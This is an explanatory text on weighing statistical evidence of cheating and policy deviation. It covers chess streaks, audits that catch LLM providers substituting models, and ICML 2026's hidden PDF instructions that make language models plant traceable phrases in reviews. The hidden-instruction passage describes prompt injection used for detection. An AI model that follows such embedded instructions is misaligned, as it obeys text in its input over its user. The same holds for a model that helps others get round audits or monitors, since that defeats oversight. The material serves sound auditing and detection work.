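A winning streak stops just before a bad result, so its boundaries make the player look better than he is. Kenneth Regan, who devised the statistical test that the International Chess Federation (FIDE) uses to detect cheating, made this point in *Have I Been Cheating at Wordle?* (2023). After the 46 games, Nakamura played six more against the same opponent and lost two of them. Regan thought a responsible analyst should at least include those six.

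The six extra games matter because a loss is much stronger evidence than a win here. If an honest Nakamura wins 89.16% of his games and a cheat wins 97%, each win multiplies the Bayes factor for cheating by only 1.09. Each game he fails to win multiplies it by 0.28, which cancels about 15 wins. The 46 games give a Bayes factor of about 12. If Nakamura won the other four of the six extra games, and his chances in them were the same, the factor for all 52 games is 1.3.

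Regan also measured how often Nakamura chose the same moves as several chess programs. In the 46 games, his agreement with the programs was between 0.6 and 1.7 standard deviations above what Regan's model predicted, which is within the normal range. With the six extra games, it was between 0.2 standard deviations below the prediction and 0.5 above it. Nakamura had played slightly better than his rating, but his opponents had played more than 200 points below theirs, which made a long run of wins much less surprising.

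For a player this strong, moves are more useful evidence than results. Wagenmakers doubts that anyone could learn much about cheating from the wins, even with a correct analysis, because Nakamura would be expected to win nearly all these games anyway. But a program's help could change his moves even in games he would have won without it.

An accuser can choose the pattern as well as the stretch. Regan showed this with his own results at Wordle, a game in which players have six tries to guess a five-letter word. Over five days, he needed two tries on three days and three tries on the other two. Multiplying the usual frequencies of such scores gives odds of about 67,500 to 1 against. But that counts only one of the ten orders in which the scores could have come, and he had played almost 500 games in which such a run could occur. He then drew 500 random whole numbers from 0 to 17 to see whether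 any number would turn up three times in a group of five. He had planned to look for clusters of 2s and found them, but he also found clusters of 0s, and more clusters when he read down the columns instead of along the rows. An accuser could have picked out any of these.

### Simulating Nakamura's whole record

Rosenthal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, instead analysed all the games. Chess.com's chief executive had asked him to study the streaks and supplied the data, but did not pay him.

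Rosenthal first explained the effect of a long record with a coin. The probability that any particular 12 tosses are all heads is 1 in 4,096. In 10,000 tosses there are 833 separate blocks of 12, so the chance that at least one is all heads is 18.4%. This underestimates the chance of getting 12 heads in a row, because a run can also begin in one block and end in the next. When he simulated 10,000 tosses 1,000 times, 69.8% of the simulations contained at least 12 heads in a row.

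For chess he needed the probability of each result in each game. He had 293,047 games by seven top players, including 57,421 by Nakamura between 2014 and 2024, and fitted this formula for White's expected score:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(A − B + 18)/381))

A and B are the ratings of White and Black, and the 18 represents White's small advantage from moving first. He fitted a second curve for draws, which are most common between players of similar strength. Subtracting half the probability of a draw from the expected score gives the probability of a win.

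Rosenthal then had to check whether he could multiply these probabilities, because successive games might be related. Maharaj and colleagues, for example, expected a player who has just lost to get frustrated and play badly. Rosenthal subtracted the expected score from the actual score in each of Nakamura's games, and found almost no correlation between these differences from one game to the next. The raw scores were slightly correlated, but the ratings accounted for that.

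Rosenthal defined a streak as a run with no losses and at most one draw. Nakamura had 21 streaks of at least 25 games that each had a probability below 1 in 200, and the disputed one was the eleventh most improbable. The most improbable, a run of 41 games in March 2020, had a probability of 1 in 6,943. His longest streak, of 121 games, had a probability of 12.8%, because his opponents' average rating was 1,579, about half his own.

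Rosenthal simulated all 57,421 games 10,000 times, using the actual ratings and colours. In 45% of these simulated careers, the most improbable streak was at least as improbable as Nakamura's. He also compared the second most improbable streak in each career with Nakamura's second, the third with Nakamura's third, and so on. The most unusual result among his 21 comparisons was that Nakamura had four streaks with probabilities of 1 in 2,437 or less, which happened in 12.3% of the simulations. That would not be striking even if Rosenthal had made only one comparison.

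### Kramnik's objections

According to Svensen, Kramnik said an early version of the study contained at least "five major mistakes". Some of his objections were reasonable, and Rosenthal reran the analysis to answer them.

Kramnik objected to mixing games with different time limits. Rosenthal repeated the analysis with only Nakamura's 35,449 three-minute games, and the probability of the disputed streak rose to 1 in 231. Kramnik also argued that if Nakamura had cheated, his games would distort the model of normal play. Rosenthal fitted the curves again without Nakamura's games, which raised the probability to 1 in 192. In simulations using those curves, 55% produced a streak at least as improbable as the disputed one.

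Another complaint was that the early version used Elo's formula, although Chess.com calculates its ratings with the Glicko system. Glicko's formula needs a measure of how uncertain each rating is, which the site could not provide, so Rosenthal fitted his own curve. This changed the estimated probability of the disputed streak from 1 in 830 to 1 in 521.

Kramnik also asked why Nakamura had so many more of these streaks than Magnus Carlsen. Nakamura had 21 and Carlsen had one, even though Carlsen's average rating was higher. Carlsen had played only 5,104 games on the site, and he outrated his opponents by an average of 242 points, compared with 400 for Nakamura.

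The rerun without Nakamura's games in the model also predicted more remarkable streaks than he actually had. The disputed streak was his sixth most improbable in three-minute games, and in 98% of the simulations the sixth most improbable streak was at least as improbable. The difference could be luck, or the model may overrate his chances in some kinds of game.

Rosenthal acknowledges that one problem remains in every version. A player who cheated consistently would have a very high rating, and his wins would then look normal for that rating. Leaving his games out when fitting the curves does not help, because his rating still comes from them. A player who cheated in every second game might have no long streaks. The study shows that the streaks are not evidence of cheating, but it can't show that Nakamura never cheated. The same problem would arise if an operator had estimated the probabilities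 in an AI agent's claimed policy from logs in which the agent was already deviating.

No ruling has settled the statistical argument. In July 2026 FIDE's ethics commission banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, mainly over his public statements about two other grandmasters, David Navara and the late Daniel Naroditsky. The charges had grown after FIDE's Fair Play Commission reported on unfounded cheating accusations and cyberbullying (FIDE, 2026). FIDE said the ethics commission had not decided whether Kramnik's method was valid, and could not have, because he had not fully disclosed it. Kramnik appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which scheduled a hearing for 4 December 2026 (RIA Novosti, *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE*, 2026).

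### Choosing which part of an agent's log to test

Suppose the purchasing agent's log contains 10,000 ties instead of 20. That is 500 separate blocks of 20, and in each block an agent that follows its claimed policy has a 0.26% chance of giving supplier X at least 5 wins. The chance that this happens in at least one block is 72%, and higher if the blocks can start anywhere. A rival supplier who searches the whole log will therefore usually find a stretch at least as suspicious as the original 5 wins in 20, even if nobody interfered with the agent.

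The simplest protection is to choose the stretch of the log before looking at the results. The accuser can define it by dates, complete sessions or software version, but not by what the agent did. If something in the log prompted the suspicion, the accuser can test that suspicion on later entries. A supplier who notices 5 wins in 20 ties in March can ask for the ties from April.

The accuser can also analyse the whole log, which works well if the deviation lasted a long time. A short deviation would be too small to notice in the total. If the agent favoured X in 25% of ties for only 20 ties, X would gain about 4 extra wins on top of an expected 500, and chance alone typically moves that total by about 22. To look for a short deviation, the accuser has to specify how long it might have lasted and where it could have begun, then average over the possibilities, as with the two-headed coin. With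 nearly 10,000 possible starting points, 5 wins in 20 are far from enough evidence of a deviation.

Information from outside the results can narrow the search. If the operator's records show that it replaced the model just before the 6,000th tie, the accuser has a reason to test the ties that follow, whatever they contain. This reason is weaker if the operator made dozens of changes and the accuser picked the one that came before a good run for X.

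A monitor that checks the agent continually and stops when something looks wrong cannot fix the end of the stretch in advance. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, point out that repeating an ordinary test after every new result raises the rate of false alarms. They propose a test for chess that stays valid however often anyone checks it. A simple version for the purchasing agent keeps a running figure that starts at 1 and is multiplied by 5 whenever X wins a tie and by 0.79 whenever X loses one. This figure is the Bayes factor from the original example, updated after each tie. If the agent follows its claimed policy, Ville's inequality guarantees that the figure has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. The guarantee applies only if the monitor starts counting at a point chosen in advance, so it doesn't hold for an accuser who reads the log first and starts counting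 at X's first win in a good run.

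## Audits of hosted language models: how deviation rates differ between operators

The prior in the Nakamura calculations came from a former champion's guess about how common cheating is. People who accuse a company of misrepresenting its language model can base their prior on test results instead, because researchers have tested dozens of companies that host models and published how many failed.

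Most people who use a large language model send their requests to a provider, a company that runs the model on its own computers. The provider is the operator, and its claimed policy is the model it names, which assigns a definite probability to every possible answer. Smaller models and compressed copies cost less to run, so a provider can save money by running one of them under the original name. A customer who gets answers that seem unusual for the named model may accuse the provider of making this substitution.

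Any long answer is improbable even when the provider runs the model it claims to run, so auditors compare the provider's text with text from a trusted copy of that model.

### How Model Equality Testing compares two samples

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. They applied it to Llama models, whose developer, Meta, publishes the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so anyone with enough hardware can run an authentic copy. An audit has five steps:

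1. Choose the prompts. The main set had 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, each with an instruction to continue the paragraph.
2. Collect about 10 answers per prompt from the provider and the same number from the authentic copy.
3. Pair up answers to the same prompt, and count the positions at which both have the same character.
4. Average these counts for pairs within the authentic sample, for pairs within the provider's sample, and for mixed pairs. Add the two within-sample averages and subtract twice the average for mixed pairs.
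5. Find out how large this result gets by chance, for example by shuffling all the answers into two random groups many times. The share of shuffles that give a result at least as large is the p-value.

Suppose two answers from the authentic copy match at 12 positions on average. If the provider runs the same model, pairs of its answers and mixed pairs will also match at about 12, so the result will be close to 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If the provider's answers are unusually repetitive, its own pairs might match at 20 positions and the mixed pairs at 11, which gives 12 + 20 − 22 = 10.

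In simulations with 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting an altered model. The alterations included quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. The test detected swaps to a different model more easily, catching all of them except those within the Llama family, where it caught about three quarters.

### What the rank-based uniformity test does differently

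A provider might recognise an auditor who sends the same prompt ten times, and answer with the model it claims to use. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) needs only one answer per prompt from the provider and uses prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT.

For each prompt, the auditor generates 100 answers from the authentic copy. The auditor then scores each of these answers, and the provider's, by how far down the authentic model's list of likely next tokens its tokens fall. If the provider's answer scores higher than 63 of the 100, its rank is 0.63. When the provider runs the same model, its answer is one more draw from that model, so every rank is equally likely, and the ranks from 100 prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the provider runs another model, the ranks might bunch near 1, because the authentic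 model assigns the answers' wording low probability. A standard test measures how far the ranks depart from an even spread.

This method does use how improbable the answers are, but it compares each answer with what the model usually writes for the same prompt. With the same number of requests to the provider, it detected most kinds of change better than Model Equality Testing. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit quantization in two of the three models Zhu and colleagues tried.

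The rank-based test needs the model's internal probabilities, so it works only for models the auditor can run. Model Equality Testing needs only output text, so an auditor can also use it to compare a reseller's service with the official one.

### What the audits found

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine providers. An endpoint is one model offered by one provider. The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints, and results varied greatly between providers.

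| Provider | Endpoints flagged |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 of 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 3 of 4 |
| Groq | 2 of 4 |
| Replicate | 1 of 2 |
| Fireworks | 1 of 4 |
| Azure, Deepinfra, Together | 0 of 4 each |
| Anyscale | 0 of 1 |

Liang co-founded Together AI, which passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication. The models in this audit are now old, so the table is better evidence of how much providers can differ than of which ones to trust today.

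*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied unofficial resellers, which sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official services are unavailable. The researchers found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested eight models at each of three services. Their main tool was LLMmap, a program that sends an endpoint a fixed set of questions and compares its answers with those of a library of known models to find the closest match. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the best match was not the advertised model. The three services had five, two and four mismatches out of eight.

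At two of the services, "GPT-5" answered most like GLM-4-9B, a small open model, which suggests a cheaper substitute. But one endpoint advertised as GPT-4o-mini matched the larger GPT-4o, and another advertised as GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5. A reseller trying to save money would have no reason to make those swaps, so the fingerprinting may have been wrong.

Later audits found lower rates. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, flagged 7 of 28 endpoints at six resellers. They asked about facts so obscure that different models tend to give different answers, while the genuine model gives the same answer each time, even if it is wrong.

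Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, identified models from one-word answers to requests such as "Name a poet". He tested 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can choose which provider handles their requests. Four did not match the claimed model.

BazaarLink's *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026) reports the lowest rate of confirmed signals. Ten of 171 reseller endpoints showed some sign of substitution in April 2026, but only 2 of 149 did so repeatedly. BazaarLink sells access to models itself, so it has an interest in the market's reputation.

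| Audit | Endpoints | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Llama models at nine providers | 11 of 31 (35%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three unofficial resellers | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Fang and colleagues | Six resellers | 7 of 28 (25%) |
| BazaarLink | Resellers | 10 of 171 (6%) |
| Parikh | Open models on OpenRouter | 4 of 96 (4%) |

These percentages are not yet base rates of deviation, because the auditors chose different kinds of provider and used different tests, and the meaning of a flag varied between audits.

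### What a flag does not show

Parikh compared each of 96 endpoints with other providers of the same model and flagged the 22 that differed significantly. Eighteen of those 22 still matched the claimed model better than any of the other 93 models in his library, so most of the flagged endpoints were not swapped models.

He then investigated the remaining four. An endpoint that claimed to serve Kimi K2.5 matched the older Kimi K2. Other providers' Kimi K2.5 also matched Kimi K2 when he turned off its reasoning, so the cause was probably that setting. Two cases remain unresolved. One was the developer's own service, which may have been running a newer release under an older name.

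Only one endpoint seems to have served a different model from the one advertised. It was advertised as Llama 4 Maverick, but when Parikh asked for its name, it usually answered that it was Gemma 4, a Google model. Models split text into tokens differently, and for three test messages the endpoint billed him for 20, 43 and 24 tokens, which are exactly Gemma 4's counts. Maverick's are 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release, but did not address the token counts. Six days after Parikh reported the finding, OpenRouter no longer listed the endpoint.

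Reduced precision can also trigger a flag, but whether it counts as a deviation depends on what the provider claimed. A provider that advertises an 8-bit copy and runs one has kept to its policy. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of providers, penalises only undisclosed differences.

Bugs can have the same effect. When Zhu and colleagues tested a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, Model Equality Testing flagged it in every trial, while the rank-based test flagged it in 19%. The service seemed to be dropping the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After they put the space back, Model Equality Testing flagged the model in 21% of trials.

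Many providers also add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested five models with three different system prompts each, changing nothing else. Model Equality Testing wrongly reported a different model in 10 of the 15 comparisons, and the rank-based test did so in 8. For three of the five models, a system prompt containing a single space was enough to make Model Equality Testing give this false result. Wang and colleagues also found that 44% of the 75 OpenRouter endpoints they checked departed from the model's official message format, in some cases because of hidden prompts.

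A flag's strength as evidence is its Bayes factor, the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. In a controlled trial by Zhang and colleagues, Model Equality Testing detected 81.33% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 4.67% of honest endpoints, a Bayes factor of about 17. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it detected every swap but also flagged 67% of unchanged models that had added prompts, a Bayes factor of 1.5. If the prior probability of a swap is 10%, a flag raises it to 66% in the first setting and 14% in the second. So if a provider has probably added a prompt, a flag from this test is weak evidence that the provider swapped the model.

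Auditors can make their tests tolerate more ordinary variation, but the tests then miss more real deviations. In *API-TAIL* (2026), TokenRhythm Technologies ran authentic models under 16 to 19 ordinary configurations and flagged an endpoint only if its output looked stranger than is usual for any of them. The false positive rate was 6.9% or lower at each of 26 endpoints that the company judged honest. When the company simulated a provider that sent 10% of requests to the previous release of a model, the test caught the substitution only 33% of the time in one setting and 69% in another. The company also adapted Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test to be equally tolerant, and neither ever caught the substitution in the setting where they were tried.

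Passing an audit does not prove compliance either. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its fingerprint at all three resellers that Zhang and colleagues tested, but it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly through them, compared with 84% through the official service. They suspect that the resellers ran the right model but limited how long it could reason. A provider could also switch to the right model whenever it recognises an audit, and *Trust from afar*, a paper on verifying remote models, notes that no statistical test can rule this out on its own.

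### Correcting a flag rate for the test's errors

The flags in an audit include deviating endpoints that the test caught and compliant ones that it flagged by mistake:

flag rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

true rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

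If a test catches 80% of deviating endpoints, wrongly flags 5% of compliant ones, and flags 11% of all endpoints, the true deviation rate is (11 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 8%. Out of 1,000 endpoints, 80 deviate and the test catches 64 of them. It also flags 46 of the 920 compliant endpoints, for a total of 110 flags. About 42% of the flags are therefore false, and the formula can't show which ones.

The estimated deviation rate also depends on what share of deviating endpoints the test catches. If it catches only 40%, because providers recognise some audits and behave well during them, the same 11% flag rate implies that 17% of endpoints deviate.

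For the reseller audit, the false positive rate matters most. Zhang and colleagues measured LLMmap's errors on six endpoints that they set up themselves, three honest and three with substitutes. It wrongly flagged 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. With those figures the correction changes little:

(45.83 − 3) ÷ (95 − 3) ≈ 46.6%

LLMmap did much worse in tests by Fang and colleagues, wrongly flagging 5 of 16 endpoints (31%) that were serving the right model. With that false positive rate and the same detection rate, the estimated true rate in the reseller audit falls to 23%.

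In another of their experiments, which varied the system prompt and other settings, LLMmap flagged 19 of 30 honest endpoints and caught 46 of 60 substitutes. Putting those rates into the formula gives about −131%. The result is negative because, at those rates, honest endpoints alone would have produced more flags than the audit found, so the rates can't be right for the reseller audit. Fang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but three honest endpoints are too few to show that LLMmap's false positive rate is as low as 3% in general.

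The small sample adds uncertainty. Even if LLMmap made no errors, 11 flags in 24 would be compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 65%. That range assumes the endpoints are independent, but each reseller runs eight of them and may treat them all alike.

The same kind of formula works within a single endpoint. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses it to estimate what share of an endpoint's answers came from a substitute, and changes any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1.

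### A prior for one operator

Even a correct average deviation rate may be wrong for a particular operator, as the contrast between Perplexity and Azure in 2024 suggests. But an operator's own record is usually too short to use alone. One confirmed deviation in ten audits would give a prior of 10%, while none would give a prior of 0%. No evidence could raise that 0%, because prior odds of zero multiplied by any Bayes factor are still zero.

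Partial pooling combines the operator's record with its group's. Suppose that deviation rates among operators of purchasing agents follow a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe how a rate varies, with parameters 0.5 and 49.5. The parameters work like an imaginary record of 0.5 deviations and 49.5 clean audits, so the average rate is 0.5 ÷ 50, or 1%. About two thirds of operators have a rate below 1%, and 1 in 20 has a rate above 3.8%.

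To get the prior for one operator, add its real record to the imaginary one:

prior = (0.5 + confirmed deviations) ÷ (50 + audits)

An operator with one deviation in ten audits has an estimated deviation rate of 1.5 ÷ 60, or 2.5%. This is the average of the group's 1% and the operator's own 10%, weighted 50 to 10. With no deviations in ten audits, the estimate is 0.5 ÷ 60, or 0.83%. The last column of the table applies the purchasing agent's Bayes factor of 90.

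| Confirmed deviations | Rate from own record | Prior with partial pooling | Probability of deviation given the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits yet | none | 1% | 48% |
| 0 in 10 | 0% | 0.83% | 43% |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 2.5% | 70% |
| 10 in 100 | 10% | 7% | 87% |

Given the same log, deviation is therefore more likely than not for an operator with one past deviation, but not for one with a clean record. The last two rows have the same rate of deviation, but the prior is much closer to 10% after 100 audits than after ten.

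The method assumes that the audits looked for the kind of deviation alleged. None of the audits of hosted models could supply a prior for the purchasing agent, because a company that swaps models to save money has a different motive from one that favours a supplier.

### Which comparison group to use

Every operator belongs to many groups, and their rates can differ widely. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between them the reference class problem.

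Fang and colleagues flagged 25% of all the endpoints they tested, 6 of the 11 that claimed to serve Claude models, and none of the 6 at a reseller they call Platform 4. If Platform 4 started selling another Claude model, the flag rate to start from could be 25%, 55% or 0%, depending on which group of endpoints is used. Price might matter too. Seven resellers offered Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, and Fang and colleagues flagged the low-priced version at five of them but the higher-priced version at only one. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that price did not predict how much accuracy an endpoint lost.

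The deviation rate also depends on whether the auditor counts endpoints or requests. The endpoint that seems to have served Gemma 4 was only 1 of the 96 that Parikh tested. But when he sent ten requests for Llama 4 Maverick without choosing a provider, four came back with that endpoint's token counts. Someone who bought Maverick through OpenRouter's default routing would need the share of requests affected, not the share of endpoints.

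A narrow group resembles the operator more closely but contains fewer cases, so its rate is less certain, and no formula determines which group is correct. Partial pooling reduces the need to choose by using a multilevel model to combine the reseller's record, the rate for Claude models and the overall rate, giving more weight to those with more data.

The adjudicator can also choose the group before seeing the evidence, using features that plausibly affect the motive or opportunity to deviate. Otherwise an accuser can search for a group with a high deviation rate, much as Kramnik could search for a streak.

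Calculating the result for each reasonable group also helps, because the choice of group may not affect the decision. With a Bayes factor of 90, priors of 25% and 55% give probabilities of 97% and 99%, so an adjudicator would probably decide the same way with either. A prior of 1% gives 48%, so the parties would have good reason to argue over whether 1% or 25% was right.

### Whether to judge an operator by its group's record

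An honest reseller might object that other resellers' conduct is no evidence about its own. A standard example in the philosophy of law supports this objection. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. Any given spectator has a 50.1% chance of having sneaked in, yet few people think the organiser should win a lawsuit against a spectator on that basis alone. Philosophers disagree about why, but one common explanation is that the statistic would be the same if this spectator had paid.

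The objection is strong against an adjudicator who upholds an accusation because of the group's rate, but weaker against one who only uses that rate as a prior. An adjudicator who ignores the group still needs some other prior and has to justify it. An adjudicator who wants to protect honest members of a bad group can also require strong evidence about the accused operator itself, however high the prior is.

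Partial pooling also lets an operator's own record outweigh its group's as its audits accumulate. In the purchasing example, the group's record counts for as much as 50 audits, which is reasonable only if operators are fairly similar. When they differ greatly, the group should count for less. Fitting a Beta distribution to the 2024 audit of Llama providers, where the group average was 35%, gives the group a weight of only about 1.5 tests. With that weight, a provider that passed all four of its tests would have an estimated flag rate of about 10%, and one that failed all four would have a rate of about 82%. These estimates probably give the four tests too much weight, because a provider's endpoints may share the same software and fail together.

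The group's record still affects new operators most, because they have no records of their own. They can change this by inviting audits, but they have to pay for them because of what other operators did.

### When unproven accusations raise the next prior

The formula for the prior counts confirmed deviations. If someone enters unproven accusations instead, each one makes the next more likely to succeed.

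Suppose an operator passed nine audits and the tenth produced a flag that nobody investigated. The nine clean audits give a prior of about 0.85%. If the test catches 80% of deviations and has a false positive rate of 5%, as in the earlier illustration, the flag has only a 12% chance of being a real deviation. Allowing for this, the operator's prior is about 1.0%, and the purchasing agent's log raises the probability of deviation to 48%. If the operator's record instead lists the flag as a confirmed deviation, the prior is 2.5% and the log raises the probability to 70%.

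An adjudicator who upholds accusations that are more likely than not to be true would then uphold this one. The record would show two deviations in 11 audits, which gives a prior of 4.1%, and another log with the same Bayes factor would raise the probability of a deviation to 79%. By that point, the operator's record would include two deviations that nobody had confirmed.

The choice of whom to audit can also contribute to the loop. If auditors mostly check operators that someone has already accused, and publish only the failures, those operators will accumulate flags, and the audits they pass won't count in their favor. Their flags also raise the group's average, which raises the prior for members that nobody has accused.

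Several precautions weaken the loop. Auditors can choose some operators at random and record every result, including those that show no deviation. They can count a deviation as confirmed only when separate evidence supports it, such as the token counts in Parikh's case or the operator's own configuration records. For an uncertain case, they can add the probability of a deviation to the count instead of 1, so the flag above would add 0.12. They also need to keep the disputed log out of the record that sets the prior, or the same evidence will count twice.

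A customer can act on weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to avoid an endpoint if it fails any one of four checks. This is sensible for a customer, who may lose little by going elsewhere, but a single failed check should not be counted as a deviation on the operator's record.

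## Evidence designed so that an innocent match is almost impossible

Auditors of hosted models have to judge text that an honest provider might also have produced, so their tests always raise some false alarms. Someone who expects a dispute can prepare better evidence. In 2026 the organisers of a machine learning conference did this by hiding randomly chosen phrases in the papers they sent out for review. The operator of an AI agent can do it by recording the source of the agent's random choices. A chance match then becomes so unlikely that the strength of the evidence depends almost entirely on how likely other errors are.

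### Hidden phrases at ICML 2026

In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 papers and had two policies on reviewers' use of language models. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text. The conservative policy banned any use, but the organisers did not impose it on anyone who had asked for the permissive one. For a reviewer under the ban, the claimed policy was to write the review without a language model, and using one was a deviation.

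*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers enforced the ban. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then hid an instruction in the paper's PDF telling any language model that read the file to put both phrases in its review. A person reading the PDF would not normally see the instruction. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed it more than 80% of the time.

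The organisers found the phrases in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, written by 506 reviewers who were under the ban. Someone read each review to check that it wasn't just mentioning the hidden instruction, and the organisers then deleted the reviews. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were authors who had to review in return for submitting their own work, and the organisers rejected their 497 papers.

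The method mainly catches people who give the PDF to a language model and paste its answer into the review. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that it was easy to get around and was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, so many reviewers probably escaped it. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an anonymous survey in which 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. If only a fifth of such users would leave both phrases in a review, a review without them lowers the probability of deviation from 22.5% to 19%.

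### Why the guarantee does not depend on how people write

Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* because detectors that judge style can repeatedly accuse the same innocent person, one who writes like a language model. Writing habits also change, so old reviews are a poor guide to how often people will use a given expression next year.

When the organisers draw phrases at random, the randomness comes from their draw rather than from the reviewer, so the text of a review can be treated as fixed. If a review written without a language model contains k phrases from a dictionary of N, the probability that a single drawn phrase is among those k is k/N, because the draw was independent of the text. This holds whichever phrases the reviewer used and whatever the reasons for using them.

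The number of dictionary phrases in a review matters because a review containing the whole dictionary would match every time. Rao and colleagues' test for a single review therefore ignores any review with more than a set number of these phrases.

The formula was tested on 10,022 reviews from a 2021 conference, before ChatGPT existed. One dictionary held 1,000 rare technical terms, and each review contained about 4.6 of them on average. The formula therefore predicts that a randomly drawn term will appear in 0.46% of reviews, and the observed rate was 0.4%.

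ICML's second phrase makes a coincidental match far less likely. A review with 20 dictionary phrases contains 190 pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2), and the whole dictionary contains about 14.4 billion (170,000 × 169,999 ÷ 2). The probability that the drawn pair is one of the 190 is about 1 in 76 million, compared with 1 in 8,500 for a single phrase.

The organisers also had to allow for the number of reviews they were checking. The probability that at least one innocent review matches is at most the sum of the probabilities for each review. This holds even if the results are related, as they could be at ICML, where everyone reviewing a paper received the same two phrases. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of at least one false flag under the ban at 0.0001. The figure would be the same for 40,000 innocent reviews that each contained nine phrases from the dictionary.

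If the sum is too high, Rao and colleagues leave out the reviews and phrases that contribute most to it. They do this before looking at which phrases they drew, because an accuser who looked first could keep the matches and drop the rest. In one test they used made-up citations, each with a random surname and year, and limited the probability of any false flag to 0.1%. The method still flagged 92% of the machine-written reviews they had planted and none of the genuine ones.

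### What caps the Bayes factor

The alternative hypothesis is that a reviewer gave the PDF to a language model and pasted in the result. In that case, both phrases appear with a probability of about 80%. If the only innocent explanation is a coincidence with a probability of 1 in 76 million, the Bayes factor is 0.8 × 76 million, or about 61 million.

However, the guarantee assumes that the draw cannot affect an innocent review, which is false if the reviewer sees the phrases. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) covers a similar effort at NeurIPS, another machine learning conference. Sören Auer, a computer scientist reviewing for NeurIPS, sometimes converts PDFs into Word documents, and this made some of the hidden instructions visible. A reviewer might quote such text in a complaint, and ICML's manual check was meant to catch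 this. It would be much harder to spot a phrase that a reviewer had copied into notes and later reused.

Suppose that 1 innocent reviewer in 10,000 ends up with both phrases by some route other than coincidence. The Bayes factor is then

0.8 ÷ (1/10,000 + 1/76,000,000) ≈ 8,000

A bigger dictionary or a third phrase would shrink the second term in the brackets but not the first, so the factor cannot rise above 8,000, however improbable a coincidence becomes.

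| Innocent reviewers who get the phrases by another route | Bayes factor with one hidden phrase | Bayes factor with two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,800 | 61 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6,700 | 790,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,700 | 8,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 720 | 800 |

The second phrase multiplies the Bayes factor by about 9,000 if coincidence is the only innocent explanation, but only by about 2 if 1 innocent reviewer in 10,000 gets the phrases some other way.

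The figure of 1 in 10,000 is only an illustration, but it gives an idea of how many people ICML might have wrongly accused. Based on Kim and colleagues' counts of reviewers' preferences, at most about 11,600 people were under the ban. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, about one of the 506 flagged reviewers would be innocent, so about 99.8% of the accusations would be right. At 1 in 1,000, about 11 would be innocent. Both numbers are far higher than the 0.0001 false flags expected from coincidence, but the great majority of accusations would still be correct.

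The accusations are this reliable partly because breaking the ban was common. Suppose a journal used the same method, but only 1 in 10,000 of its reviewers pasted in machine-written reviews. With a Bayes factor of 8,000, a flagged reviewer would have a 44% probability of having done so. An editor who used the factor of 61 million instead would calculate a probability of 99.98%.

A second flag on the same reviewer may add little. Multiplying 8,000 by 8,000 to get 64 million is valid only if the innocent causes of a flag operate independently in each review. A reviewer who converts every PDF into Word could pick up hidden phrases from several papers, just as one website update could explain four odd sessions of the expenses agent.

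### Laboratory error in DNA evidence

Forensic scientists met the same limit with DNA. A laboratory may report that a suspect's DNA profile matches a sample from a crime scene, and that only one person in a billion has that profile. But the laboratory may also have switched two samples, contaminated one or misread the result. If m is the probability that an innocent person's profile matches, and e is the probability that the laboratory reports a match between profiles that differ, the likelihood ratio is

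1 ÷ (m + e × (1 − m))

This assumes that the laboratory always reports a true match. When m is one in a billion, e determines nearly the whole result.

Suppose police find a suspect by searching a DNA database and have little other evidence, so the prior odds that the sample came from the suspect are 1 to 1,000. If the laboratory never makes mistakes, a one-in-a-billion match raises those odds to a million to 1. If the laboratory falsely reports a match 1 time in 10,000, the odds rise to only 10 to 1, and at 1 time in 1,000 they are even. Estimates of the false-match rate from around 2003 ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, although repeating a test could reduce the rate.

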